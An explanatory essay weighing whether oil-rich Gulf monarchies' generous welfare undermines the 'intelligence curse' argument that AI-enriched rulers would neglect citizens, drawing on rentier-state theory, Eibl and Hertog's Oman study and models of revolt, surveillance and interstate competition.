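# The Gulf Petrostate Objection to the Intelligence Curse: Would AI-Rich Rulers Pay Their Citizens or Neglect Them?

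## What does the Intelligence Curse claim, and what is the Gulf objection to it?

The intelligence curse is the claim that states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI can do those people's work. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) base this claim on a comparison with countries that live off oil and minerals, many of which have left most of their people poor. The Gulf petrostate objection is that Kuwait, Qatar and their neighbours also live off oil and gas, yet they give their citizens jobs, housing, schooling and health care while taxing them lightly. If oil wealth can pay for that, AI wealth might too, and people who lose their work to AI could end up comfortable and dependent on the state instead of destitute.

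### Rents, rentier states and the resource curse

Both sides borrow their vocabulary from the study of natural resources. Rent here means income from controlling a scarce resource, beyond what it costs to produce. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, defines oil rents as the value of the oil produced minus the cost of producing it. A barrel that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 yields $60 of rent.

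A rentier state gets most of its income from resource rents and little from taxing its people's work. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, the economist Ziad Daoud (2026) gives three conditions for rentier income: it comes from abroad, it takes little work to generate, and the government is its main recipient. His textbook case is Iraq, where crude oil makes up 97% of exports and supplies 90% of state income, while extraction employs only a small part of the workforce. In the Gulf, taxes bring in less than 5% of GDP, against about 25% in advanced economies and over 15% in emerging markets. Income from AI would fit Daoud's conditions loosely. It would take little human work, but much of it could come from within the country, and private companies would receive it before any government taxed it.

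The resource curse is the disputed tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth, worse government or poorer citizens. A country can suffer one of these without the others. Drago and Laine stress slow growth and poverty, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the wider debate, summarises the hypothesis as worse democracy, development and civil liberties. People on both sides of the argument can cite the Gulf monarchies, because their citizens are generally not poor but have little political power.

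Economists also disagree about how the resource curse is supposed to work. One common account is that oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, finds that past experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support this account. Drago and Laine rely on a different mechanism. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard story and objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to compare. The reply quoted the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions and what its officials choose to do. This is the version that matters here, because it concerns incentives and could in principle apply to AI as well as oil.

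### Drago and Laine's argument

Drago and Laine begin their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* with why "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies that command large resources, care about people. They give two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by posing a credible threat to the regime.

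The money that people's work brings in explains much of what makes rich countries pleasant to live in. A state that taxes a varied economy collects more when its citizens become more productive, so it has reason to build schools and roads, keep the courts reliable and provide a safety net for people who take risks. Companies have a similar reason to treat staff well when they cannot easily replace them, which is why Silicon Valley programmers got stock options and free laundry. In both cases, people can bargain because the state or the company needs their work.

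Resource rents cut that link. A government that sells oil earns nothing extra from better schools, so it invests in extracting and exporting the oil instead. Drago and Laine's starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weaker than it looks because minerals still in the ground generate no rent, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames a long history of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

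Labour-replacing AI, which would do nearly all economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people, would extend the problem to every economy. Companies would earn their money from AI systems, and states would earn theirs by taxing those companies. Educating people or supporting them through unemployment would no longer bring a return, so the investment would stop. Competition would make this worse, since a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) could fall behind one that did not.

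Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. An oil state still needs people to manage its income, staff its ministries and fill its army, but AI and robots could replace all of them. Because oil runs out, its owners also have a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Owners of AI would not have that reason, since AI does not run out and keeps improving.

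That leaves people's power to threaten or remove their rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI to help states spot nearly all serious threats, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. But they place much of their hope in votes, and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

Drago and Laine also propose using the make-up of state revenue as a warning sign. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with varied economies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Congo. They argue that the intelligence curse is taking hold when taxes on AI companies, and on the firms that serve them, approach these shares of revenue in other countries. This measure shows how far a state has stopped depending on its people's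 work, but it is a bad guide to how those people live. Norway and the Congo get nearly the same share of revenue from natural resources, yet Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and schooling. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil.

Drago and Laine forecast that, at best, people who can no longer earn will rely on "benevolent charity from powerful actors". At worst, people will earn less than they need to survive, and nobody will step in. Drago and Laine deny that any of this is inevitable, and in the exchange under the series the thesis is described as "a class of concerns" that could play out in many scenarios. They are less careful in their summary of the central chapter, where they write that resource-rich states today "neglect their citizens", without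 noting any exceptions.

### What Gulf citizens receive

The Gulf monarchies are the obvious exception. *The Rise of the Gulf States as Artificial Intelligence Powers* (2026), from the Israeli security institute INSS, describes a bargain in which the state levies no taxes, provides welfare and subsidies, and keeps an inflated public sector, and in return enjoys legitimacy without letting citizens take part in politics. The Gulf is no longer entirely tax-free, since some states charge a value-added tax, and the United Arab Emirates has had a 9% corporate tax since June 2023, as Daoud points out.

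Kuwait shows what citizens receive under this bargain. Bryn Barnard, an artist who taught there for five years, lists the benefits in *Kuwait*, an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs. The state guarantees citizens a government job and almost never fires them. They pay no income tax, and they receive free schooling and health care, housing grants, allowances and subsidies. In unstable times the emir has forgiven citizens' debts or provided a year of free groceries. Barnard compares Kuwait's GDP per head, between $33,000 and $58,000 depending on the measure, with the $6,000 to $10,000 a year of a typical basic-income proposal. This overstates the gap, because GDP per head is the country's output divided by its population, not what the state pays each citizen.

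Barnard calls most of these public-sector jobs sinecures whose purpose is to move money from the state to citizens. The arrangement is expensive enough that Project Syndicate's *The Case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income* proposed sharing oil wealth with citizens directly, as perhaps the only politically feasible way to reform the region's bloated public sectors.

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) reports that Qatar has a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month and an early retirement age of 50. The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants full automation as soon as possible, and they use the figures to promote that future. Even in Oman, which is less wealthy, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, a decline that Drago and Laine themselves quote. But *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on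 AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and asserts that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty", which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

These benefits go to citizens, who are often a minority. Barnard counts three migrant workers for every Kuwaiti, and Barnett and colleagues put migrants, who have no claim on most welfare benefits, at roughly 94% of Qatar's workforce. Because Gulf states can do without their citizens' taxes and very nearly without their labour, they resemble an automated economy more closely than most oil states do. Mahroum (2019) observed that the Emirates embraced labour-saving machines while Europe worried about them, partly because the Emirates had so few native workers.

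### The objection and its proponents

No single text sets the objection out in full. It turns up in blog posts, essays and comment threads, usually in a few sentences. Put together, it comes to this:

1. If the intelligence curse is right, rulers whose income does not depend on their people's work have no economic reason to provide for them, and by default will not.
2. Gulf rulers draw most of their income from oil and gas, tax their citizens lightly and rely on migrants for most labour.
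3. Gulf rulers have nonetheless provided their citizens with jobs, services and subsidies for decades.
4. So rulers who do not need their people's work sometimes provide for them generously.
5. Rulers enriched by AI would resemble Gulf rulers in whatever respects explain that generosity.
6. Therefore rulers enriched by AI may keep their people in comfort, and mass poverty is not the inevitable result of labour-replacing AI.

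Drago and Laine accept most of this. They write that rentier states "occasionally" produce large safety nets, and they discuss Oman. The dispute is over premise 5, and judging it requires knowing why Gulf rulers pay their citizens. Drago and Laine argue that the rulers pay because they fear revolt, and that AI would remove that fear.

The plainest version of the objection is the blogger Philip Greenspun's March 2026 post, *AI economy terminates as petrostate?* A friend who owned a three-unit building in San Francisco worried that it would lose value if AI eliminated most programming jobs. Greenspun told the friend to imagine the extreme case, in which AI and robots produce all of GDP. The United States would then be like Kuwait, where the rulers spend whatever the elite has not stolen on housing and feeding everyone, rather than expelling the citizens. The tenants might all be on public assistance,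 but the landlord would still collect rent. The government could raise the money by nationalising the 20 most successful AI companies, much as oil states nationalised their oil. Greenspun concludes that economic doom about AI makes no sense, because being a citizen of a typical petrostate "isn't terrible".

Greenspun never mentions the intelligence curse, and the post reaches its conclusion by setting Venezuela aside "for the moment". But whether an AI economy would turn out like Kuwait or like Venezuela is most of the question. Nationalisation would also help citizens only if their government could seize the richest companies in the world and wanted to share the proceeds.

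Two readers raised related points in January 2025, when Drago first posted the idea. One argued that AI would make a good life so cheap to provide that a few powerful people who cared even slightly could support everyone else, much as some people now look after animals that have no power over them. The other pointed out that many failed rentier states were poor or badly organised before they found their resource. A population that is already rich would be harder to impoverish, this reader argued, because it is harder to close a school that a generation expects to attend than never to build one. The same reader added that modest welfare payments might be worth their cost to AI companies that wanted to avoid unrest. Neither reader appealed to the Gulf, and it doesn't fit the second reader's argument well, because Kuwaitis were poor before oil, by Barnard's account, and their rulers became generous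 anyway.

Barnett and colleagues make the most ambitious case, again without naming Drago and Laine's essays. They compare humans to Qatari citizens and AI systems to Qatar's migrant workers, with perhaps thousands of robots for each person. If GDP rose tenfold, which they call very conservative, and US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could cover the shortfall in Social Security (the public pension system), lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average.

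However, they expect governments to share the money because rich democracies have redistributed more as they have grown richer. Public social spending rose from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first, and they argue that the wealthy would have stopped this long ago if they could. Qatar has little to do with this argument, since it shows how well people can live on other people's labour but not whether voters will secure the same for themselves. The historical trend doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from a century in which governments and employers needed workers, and Drago and Laine would say that this need produced the trend. In *AI & Jobs*, an essay on whether people would flourish under full automation, Anton Leicht finds that explanation more convincing than simply extrapolating the trend. But he grants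 that spending kept rising even as armies became smaller and more technical and the masses lost some of their capacity for violence.

The Qatar comparison also assumes that ordinary people would be in the position of Qatar's citizens. Gulf states decide who counts as a citizen, and they can change their decision. Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, a conversation with Barnard, describes rising pressure in Kuwait to narrow citizenship when money is short.

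These writers do not all claim the same thing. The weak form of the objection holds only that poverty is not inevitable. A few generous oil states are enough to show that living off rent does not by itself force rulers to neglect their people, which refutes the unqualified claim that resource-rich states neglect their citizens. It is a weaker objection to Drago and Laine's forecast, which already includes charity as its best outcome.

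The strong form holds that there is little to fear. Greenspun holds this view, as do Barnett and colleagues, at least for citizens of high-income democracies. Leicht calls Mechanize's optimism "deep utopia", the belief that people will share once there is enough to go round, and contrasts it with a "thin veneer" view, on which welfare and democracy last only as long as ordinary people have leverage. To get from the weak form to the strong one, a defender must show that generosity is likely, not merely possible, and that a good income is enough for people who have no say in whether it continues. Many who worry about AI would deny the second claim. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, including through voting and consumer choice, and a generous pension would not restore that influence.

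## Why are some oil-rich states generous and others not?

Some scholars expect rulers to spend oil money on the population to keep people quiet, and others expect them to keep it for themselves. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, tried to settle this disagreement by asking which oil rulers had reason to fear revolt. Drago and Laine draw on this study when they argue that Gulf rulers pay their citizens out of such fear, so their reply to the Gulf objection depends on how good the study's evidence is.

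The amount of resource rent per person does not by itself determine how rulers treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had held power in each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman's child death rate fell from 159 per thousand to 9, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The president's small circle there keeps the oil money, and the state barely exists outside the security services. The rent figures begin 24 years after the mortality figures, so they do not show that the two governments had equal means throughout.

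### Two predictions about oil money

Rentier state theory, which grew largely out of the study of the Middle East, predicts mass co-optation, in which rulers buy political quiet with broad benefits such as schools, health care and jobs. Eibl and Hertog trace this view to Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987) and to Karl's 1997 book on oil states. Beblawi and Luciani treated welfare as an almost automatic result of oil income in the region's autocracies. Herb (2017) points out in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that Karl applied her argument to exporters short of capital, including Algeria, Nigeria and Venezuela, a group that excludes Kuwait and Qatar. The theory also does not explain why a ruler would decide to share oil income, which is not automatic, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers have not done so.

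Scholars who build formal models of politics mostly predict neglect. They start from a ruler who wants to stay in power and, after that, to keep as much money as possible. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the ruler's income as:

R + N × r × φ(g)

R is income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil rents or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with g, the supply of public goods. As in Drago and Laine's account, a ruler without oil must keep g up to have something to tax. Oil raises R but doesn't change the other terms in the formula, so the economic return on welfare in an oil state is low only relative to oil income. Another clinic would bring in the same extra tax as before, but a ruler with enough oil can do without it.

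Rulers in these models also have a reason to fear healthy, educated citizens. Public goods, especially a free press and the freedom to assemble, help people organise, so in the models a revolt is more likely to succeed when the ruler provides more of them. A ruler facing a revolt can either provide enough public goods that people no longer want to revolt, or cut them until people are unable to. Cutting them reduces tax revenue, but a ruler with oil income can afford the loss. Oil also gives rebels more to gain from taking over the state. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore predict that oil rulers who depend on a small group of supporters will respond to a threat by providing fewer public goods.

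They tested this on about 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was growing and the ruler answered to the smallest group of supporters, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a drop in public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. But their index of public goods combined civil liberties, radios per head, general strikes and the availability of tax revenue data, and left out schools and hospitals. A ruler can suppress strikes and build clinics in the same year, so their result doesn't rule out generous welfare from rulers under threat.

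*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) explains neglect differently. In its model, two groups of producers could remove the ruler if they acted together. If one group proposes this, the ruler can bribe the other to refuse and punish the first with heavy taxes. The first group foresees the bribe and never makes the proposal, so the ruler keeps exploiting both groups without paying anything. Oil and mineral rents make this easier by increasing the bribe the ruler could offer, unless the producers are patient enough to hold out for a share of the rents under democracy.

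Their main case is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997 and constantly moved people in and out of favour. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, once his foreign minister, was arrested in 1977 and sentenced to death for treason, but became prime minister in 1979. He was in exile by 1981 and later returned to favour as ambassador to the United States. By 1992, the country's output per head was less than half what it had been at independence in 1960. Mobutu could manage rivals one at a time because each had something to gain from him. Eibl and Hertog argue that a movement with a mass following is harder to buy off, because a ruler has to win over its supporters as well as its leaders.

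### How Oman changed course

Oman found oil in the mid-1960s, when it was one of the poorest countries in its region. For several years its people got almost nothing from the oil. Sultan Said was determined to stay out of debt and believed that schooling would encourage rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget allocated 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Up to this point Oman behaved much as the models of neglect would predict.

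A rebellion began in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman. In 1968 its leaders turned openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country, and the next year a second movement began organising discontented young Omanis outside Dhofar. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and its neighbours became richer. *Without Sultan Qaboos We Would Be Yemen*, a study of Omani politics, cites British defence documents from early 1970 in which officials feared a "micro-Vietnam" in Arabia. In July 1970, after the second movement attacked the armed forces, Qaboos overthrew his father, the Sultan, with British backing.

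Eibl and Hertog used British diplomatic records to follow what Qaboos did next. Within days he ordered new schools, health facilities and water supplies. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Pupil numbers grew from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971 and rose another 70% in 1972. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the military. Defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975, and by the following year his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

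These records are good evidence of why Qaboos spent the money. After private talks with him, British officials noted that he understood how much Oman's stability depended on rapid development, and they had little reason to flatter him in confidential reports. The records are weaker evidence that a threat is enough to make a ruler generous. Sultan Said faced the rebellion for five years without giving way, and the money reached the public only after his own family removed him. British influence also makes Oman unusual. *Without Sultan Qaboos We Would Be Yemen* reports that all but one of Said's ministers were British. Growing oil income would have let any sultan spend more, but that doesn't explain why the share going to social spending was two and a half times as high in 1971 as in 1963.

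Eibl and Hertog found a similar sequence in the other Arabian oil monarchies, including some with no colonial power present and no palace coup. But all of these states faced revolutionary movements at some point, so the region has no oil monarchy without one to compare them with.

### The test in other countries

Eibl and Hertog therefore turned to worldwide data. They expected lasting welfare to result from only one kind of threat, "centre-seeking subversion", in which an organised mass movement aims to replace the national regime. Separatists want to leave the country, and better schools everywhere will not usually change their minds. Governments tend to fight them or punish their region by withdrawing services. Money also matters, because a poor state that hires more soldiers may have to cut its schools, whereas an oil state can often pay for both.

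The study identified threats using expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a large dataset on political systems. A country counted as threatened from the first year experts judged such a movement to be a substantial danger to the regime. It counted as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil rents per person.

Nobody can observe what would have happened in a threatened country without the threat, so Eibl and Hertog estimated it using generalised synthetic control. This method uses countries without a threatening movement to estimate the trends that countries share, such as the worldwide spread of schooling. It then measures how closely each threatened country followed those trends before its movement appeared, using at least ten years of earlier data, and projects the country's path forward. The estimated effect of the threat is the difference between that projection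 and what happened.

Eibl and Hertog averaged these gaps over the 15 years after a centre-seeking movement appeared:

| Outcome | Oil-rich states | Oil-poor states |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment | +15.0 percentage points (9 countries) | −0.5 points, not significant (13 countries) |
| Primary school enrolment | +9.7 points (7 countries) | −5.9 points (8 countries) |
| Health equality, 0–4 scale | +0.25 (14 countries) | −0.01, not significant (16 countries) |
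| Education equality, 0–4 scale | +0.22 (16 countries) | −0.09, weakly significant (16 countries) |

On the two equality scales, zero means that about three-quarters of people lack access to decent basic care or schooling, and four means that fewer than 5% do, so a gain of a quarter of a point is modest. The rise in secondary enrolment is large. It is also more informative than the change in primary enrolment, because secondary schools cost more and many countries already had nearly full primary enrolment.

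The pattern does not depend on the Gulf. It held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa. It also held when they kept only the first threatened country in each region, in case neighbours had copied one another. A second statistical method gave similar results for health equality, education equality and secondary enrolment, but an unclear result for primary enrolment. The education equality finding was less stable than the others and lost statistical significance in some versions of the test.

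The contrast with separatism is less convincing. In oil-rich states that faced separatists, education equality rose by 0.36, more than it did after centre-seeking movements, but primary enrolment fell by 8.9 points. The first figure comes from five countries and the second from three, too few to show that separatist threats never lead to welfare.

The main finding holds for leftist movements, the most common kind, but not for religious and fascist ones taken together. Eibl and Hertog suggest that rulers respond with welfare when rebels demand redistribution, though they had few non-leftist cases to study. They also found no effect when they replaced oil rents with mineral rents or foreign aid. Those sums are much smaller, so an effect would be hard to detect, and it is unclear whether the finding applies to rents in general or only to oil.

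Threats may also not be random, since bad public services may themselves cause rebellion and oil may make rebels demand more. Eibl and Hertog reduced this problem by matching countries on their earlier trends, but could not remove it. They also had to rely mostly on outcomes such as enrolment, because government spending records are patchy.

Welfare did not replace force. Physical repression increased after every type of threat, in oil-rich and oil-poor states alike, which is consistent with Qaboos building up his schools and army together. An earlier study by Nimah Mazaheri, which Eibl and Hertog review, found that oil was associated with more welfare where protests were peaceful and less where they were violent. Both studies may be right, because Mazaheri looked at year-to-year changes, and fighting can close schools in the short run even if the government later builds more of them.

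### Is neglect the default?

Eibl and Hertog find that a certain kind of threat raises welfare in oil states. Drago and Laine quote them for the broader view that oil rulers neglect their people unless something forces them not to. Eibl and Hertog do write that, all else being equal, they expect "narrow kleptocratic coalitions with limited welfare provision", but they take this expectation from the formal models, before they come to their own data. They say that they did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers without oil, and that their method could not do so.

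Other researchers have compared oil states with the rest of the world, and most report that higher resource rents are associated with lower spending on health and education, higher child mortality and fewer children in secondary school. But many of these studies are flawed because they control for GDP per head. This means they compare countries with the same average income, even though oil itself raises that income.

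Controlling for GDP can make oil look harmful even when it saves lives. Suppose a country has a GDP of $5,000 per head, and 80 of every thousand young children die. It discovers oil, GDP per head rises to $20,000, and the government spends some of the money on clinics, which cuts deaths to 40 per thousand. A study that controls for GDP will compare this country with others that reached $20,000 by building up industries and skills, where deaths might be 15 per thousand. Oil then appears to cause 25 extra deaths per thousand, although it prevented 40. The right comparison is with the same country without oil, which nobody can observe but which would probably have stayed poorer.

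A few studies avoid this by controlling only for conditions that existed before the oil. Eibl and Hertog cite two, by Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui (2013) and by José Pineda and Francisco Rodríguez (2010), and both found that resources improve human development. Eibl and Hertog's main models control for GDP per head, but they report that their central findings held up in versions without any controls of this kind.

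How researchers measure oil wealth can bias the results in the same direction. Many divide a country's resource exports or rents by its GDP. If two countries each earn $1 billion from oil, but one has a GDP of $2 billion and the other $20 billion, the first will look ten times as dependent because it is poorer. Herb argues that such figures measure poverty as much as rents, and prefers rents per person. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured oil as a share of GDP and also controlled for income per head, so their results are open to both objections.

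This leaves Drago and Laine without good statistical evidence for the claim that neglect is normal. But it doesn't prove that oil rulers are generous by default, because a positive average could come from democracies and threatened autocracies even if unthreatened autocracies did nothing.

The quality of political institutions, as well as fear, could separate generous oil states from the rest. Cabrales and Hauk found in *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources* that natural resources are associated with lower levels of education and skill in countries with bad political institutions, and higher levels in countries with good ones. That fits Norway but fits Oman badly, because Qaboos had to create a national administration while he was expanding welfare. Eibl and Hertog also found that threatened oil states did not generally become better at governing, though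 they became good at handing out benefits.

The amount of money per citizen must also matter. Herb notes that the three richest Gulf exporters can give most of their school and college graduates a government job at a first-world wage, which no country earning $300 a head from oil could attempt. But Equatorial Guinea shows that rulers who can afford to be generous may not choose to be. Herb doubts that worldwide regressions can separate the effects of so many conditions using so few countries, and recommends careful case studies instead. By that standard, the strongest evidence that fear made rulers generous is the documentary record from Oman, which shows what the people in charge feared and how they responded.

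### Welfare after the threat had passed

The Omani left had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government went on providing generous public services for decades. If rulers paid only while they were in danger, Qaboos could have closed the schools once he had won. Eibl and Hertog say that welfare systems tend to persist because people come to depend on them and because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. People's dependence could keep welfare going even if the ruler faced no threat, but a rally matters only to a ruler whom it could hurt. Oman's history doesn't show which reason kept the services going, because Qaboos defeated one set of rebels but his people never lost the means to rebel again.

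## Would rulers enriched by AI have reason to pay their citizens?

Drago and Laine acknowledge that fear of revolt made Oman's rulers generous, but they do not expect such fear to work again. When Drago first posted the idea in January 2025, he wrote in a footnote that Oman's model would not solve the intelligence curse, though Norway's might. In *The Intelligence Curse*, he and Laine call fear of revolt "less relevant" than good institutions or a varied economy. They doubt that benefits won through fear would last. They also argue that fear does not change the ruler's underlying incentives, and that AI would remove the fear.

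### Fear and its removal

Drago and Laine argue that a threat of revolt does not "break" the resource curse, because the state still has an incentive to put its people last. Qaboos built schools because neglect had become dangerous, but his oil income never depended on whether Omanis could read. If the danger passed, he would still have an economic reason to neglect them.

This is correct, but it applies to Norway too. Norwegian voters can throw out a government that neglects them, but that threat doesn't make their work more profitable to the state. Drago and Laine say that Norway broke the curse "through excellent governance alone". If votes count as breaking the curse and revolts do not, the reason must be that votes are a more reliable check on rulers.

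The argument about force is more serious. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase the state's infrastructural power, its ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions. A government that could analyse every phone call and camera feed might find the organisers of a movement like Dhofar's before they had any followers. If it missed them, cheap autonomous drones could defeat them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that AI systems loyal to a single person could replace all of them. A ruler with such systems would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

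Rulers already use force and surveillance in this way. Singh, Bodea and Higashijima (2014), in *Oil and Civil Conflict*, studied 148 countries between 1960 and 2009 and found that oil-rich states with higher military spending had a lower risk of conflict breaking out. This is only a correlation, but governments that expect trouble tend to arm themselves, which would normally link higher spending to a higher risk of conflict. China's leaders responded to the revolts in Cairo and Tunisia by investing more in internet surveillance, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*.

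Some papers suggest that AI could make rulers less secure. Drago and Laine take their idea of an AI-powered "despotic Leviathan" from *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which also warns of an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority because groups outside government have powerful AI too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because hackers and hostile AI agents could attack them remotely, AI agents would lack the loyalty and sense of sacrifice that strong states depend on, and automation would leave more citizens redundant and disaffected.

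Most of these dangers would give a ruler no reason to be generous, because building clinics does not stop a foreign hacker or a disloyal AI system. Welfare could reduce only the anger of redundant citizens, which surveillance also targets, so a ruler could be in great danger and still have no reason to pay them.

### When is welfare worth buying?

A small calculation shows how risk, wealth and cost fit together. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 and a welfare programme costs 10. A purely selfish ruler will buy it if:

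reduction in the risk of overthrow × value of power > cost of welfare

| Situation | Value of power | Risk without welfare | Risk with welfare | Gain from welfare | Cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt is a real danger | 100 | 25% | 5% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI policing prevents most revolts | 100 | 6% | 5% | 1 | 10 | No |
| AI policing, and rents grow twentyfold | 2,000 | 6% | 5% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
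| Revolt is impossible | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 | Only out of goodwill or because the law requires it |

Drago and Laine expect something like the second situation, in which welfare still makes the ruler slightly safer, but not by enough to justify the expense. The third situation is better for the Gulf objection, because a ruler with twenty times as much to lose will pay 10 to remove even half a percentage point of risk. Surveillance leads to neglect only if it reduces the risk of revolt faster than AI increases the ruler's wealth.

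The ruler might not care twenty times as much about keeping twenty times the money, but that makes little difference, because if he cares less about each extra dollar, he also minds less about spending a few on welfare.

Whether the cost of welfare would stay the same matters more. Once people can't earn a living, welfare has to replace their wages as well as provide schools and clinics. People may also demand more as their rulers grow richer, as the rebels in Dhofar did when oil money arrived and their region stayed poor. If the price of keeping people quiet also rose twentyfold, to 200, a gain of 20 would not cover it. But AI could make medicine and teaching much cheaper. If the cost of the programme fell from 10 to below 1, it would be worth paying for even in the second situation.

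The calculation also assumes that rulers either fund the whole programme or pay nothing. They could offer a small payment, but that can be worse than none. Cordella and Onder (2020) find in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that transferring a small share of oil wealth can trigger conflict, although a large transfer can prevent it.

Brookings' *Cash for peace* explains that sharing oil money leaves would-be rebels less to gain by seizing the state but gives them more money to fight with. If the government gives away most of the wealth, little remains to fight over. A small payout, however, leaves most of the wealth with the state, and the rebels can now afford to fight for it.

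Cordella and Onder cite cases with opposite results. Giving regions more control over money helped bring about the 2005 peace agreement between Indonesia and the Aceh Freedom Movement. In Colombia, a 1991 reform sent more money to local governments, which made it easier for guerrillas and paramilitaries to seize that money and finance their operations. Cordella and Onder therefore advise against starting with small payments and building up. They also find that paying people directly prevents conflict better than paying regional governments, because rebels have trouble collecting money from individuals.

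If this holds for AI wealth, the modest welfare that one early commenter expected AI companies to offer to keep people calm could backfire. Rulers would have to choose between paying generously and paying nothing, and good surveillance would make it more tempting to pay nothing. But small payments are dangerous only where people can use the money to build a fighting force, so if drones made uprisings hopeless, a ruler could safely pay very little.

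### Would competition punish generous states?

If Drago and Laine are right that a state funding a basic income could fall behind its rivals, even a ruler who wanted to share the wealth might not be able to.

*The Intelligence Curse* draws on and summarises *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states cannot organise themselves however they like because they have to survive competition and war with other states. New technology changes which kinds of society are strong enough to survive. Technology that lets people build happier societies than ever before can still make life worse if the strongest societies it allows treat people badly.

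Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield and power became centralised. Iron later allowed states to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the warrior elite, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Drones could be as cheap as iron without spreading power in the same way, because autonomous drones don't need people to carry them.

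History gives good reason to think that competition will push states to adopt AI. Japan had deliberately limited its technology for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853, according to the introduction to *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with a Google DeepMind governance director. Within 15 years, Japan had gone through the Meiji Restoration and was racing to catch up. But a state could adopt AI as quickly as its rivals and still provide for its people, as long as providing for them was cheap.

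There is less evidence that competition destroys welfare states. Genschel and Seelkopf (2015), in *The Competition State*, discuss an older prediction that competition for mobile capital would make welfare states wither away, and describe the propositions behind it as precarious and lacking rigorous empirical support. This is only modestly reassuring, because schools and health care helped to pay for themselves by making workers more productive. If AI did the work, schools and health care would no longer give a state that advantage over its rivals.

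The cost of welfare would still matter, but it might be tiny. In the illustration, it falls from a tenth of the value of power to half a percent once rents have grown. Suppose two states repeatedly reinvest everything they have in AI, except that one first spends half a percent on its people each time. After ten rounds, that state would be about 5% behind. This could decide a very close race, but in a race that close the ruler couldn't afford palaces either.

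Drago and Laine reply that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, and that geopolitical tensions have risen despite record wealth. They accept that abundance would ease the pressure and might leave people materially comfortable. Their claim that generous states "could fall behind" is therefore plausible in an arms race that absorbs nearly all available resources, but much less plausible in ordinary rivalry between very rich states.

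If one state or company came to dominate the world, competition would end and nobody could punish it for either generosity or neglect. Drago and Laine think it more likely that several powers will coexist.

### Goodwill and law

When revolt is impossible, a selfish ruler gains nothing by paying for citizens' welfare, however cheap it is. But one early commenter argued that a ruler who cared about them even slightly might still pay, since a ruler with 2,000 would give up only half a percent of it by spending 10.

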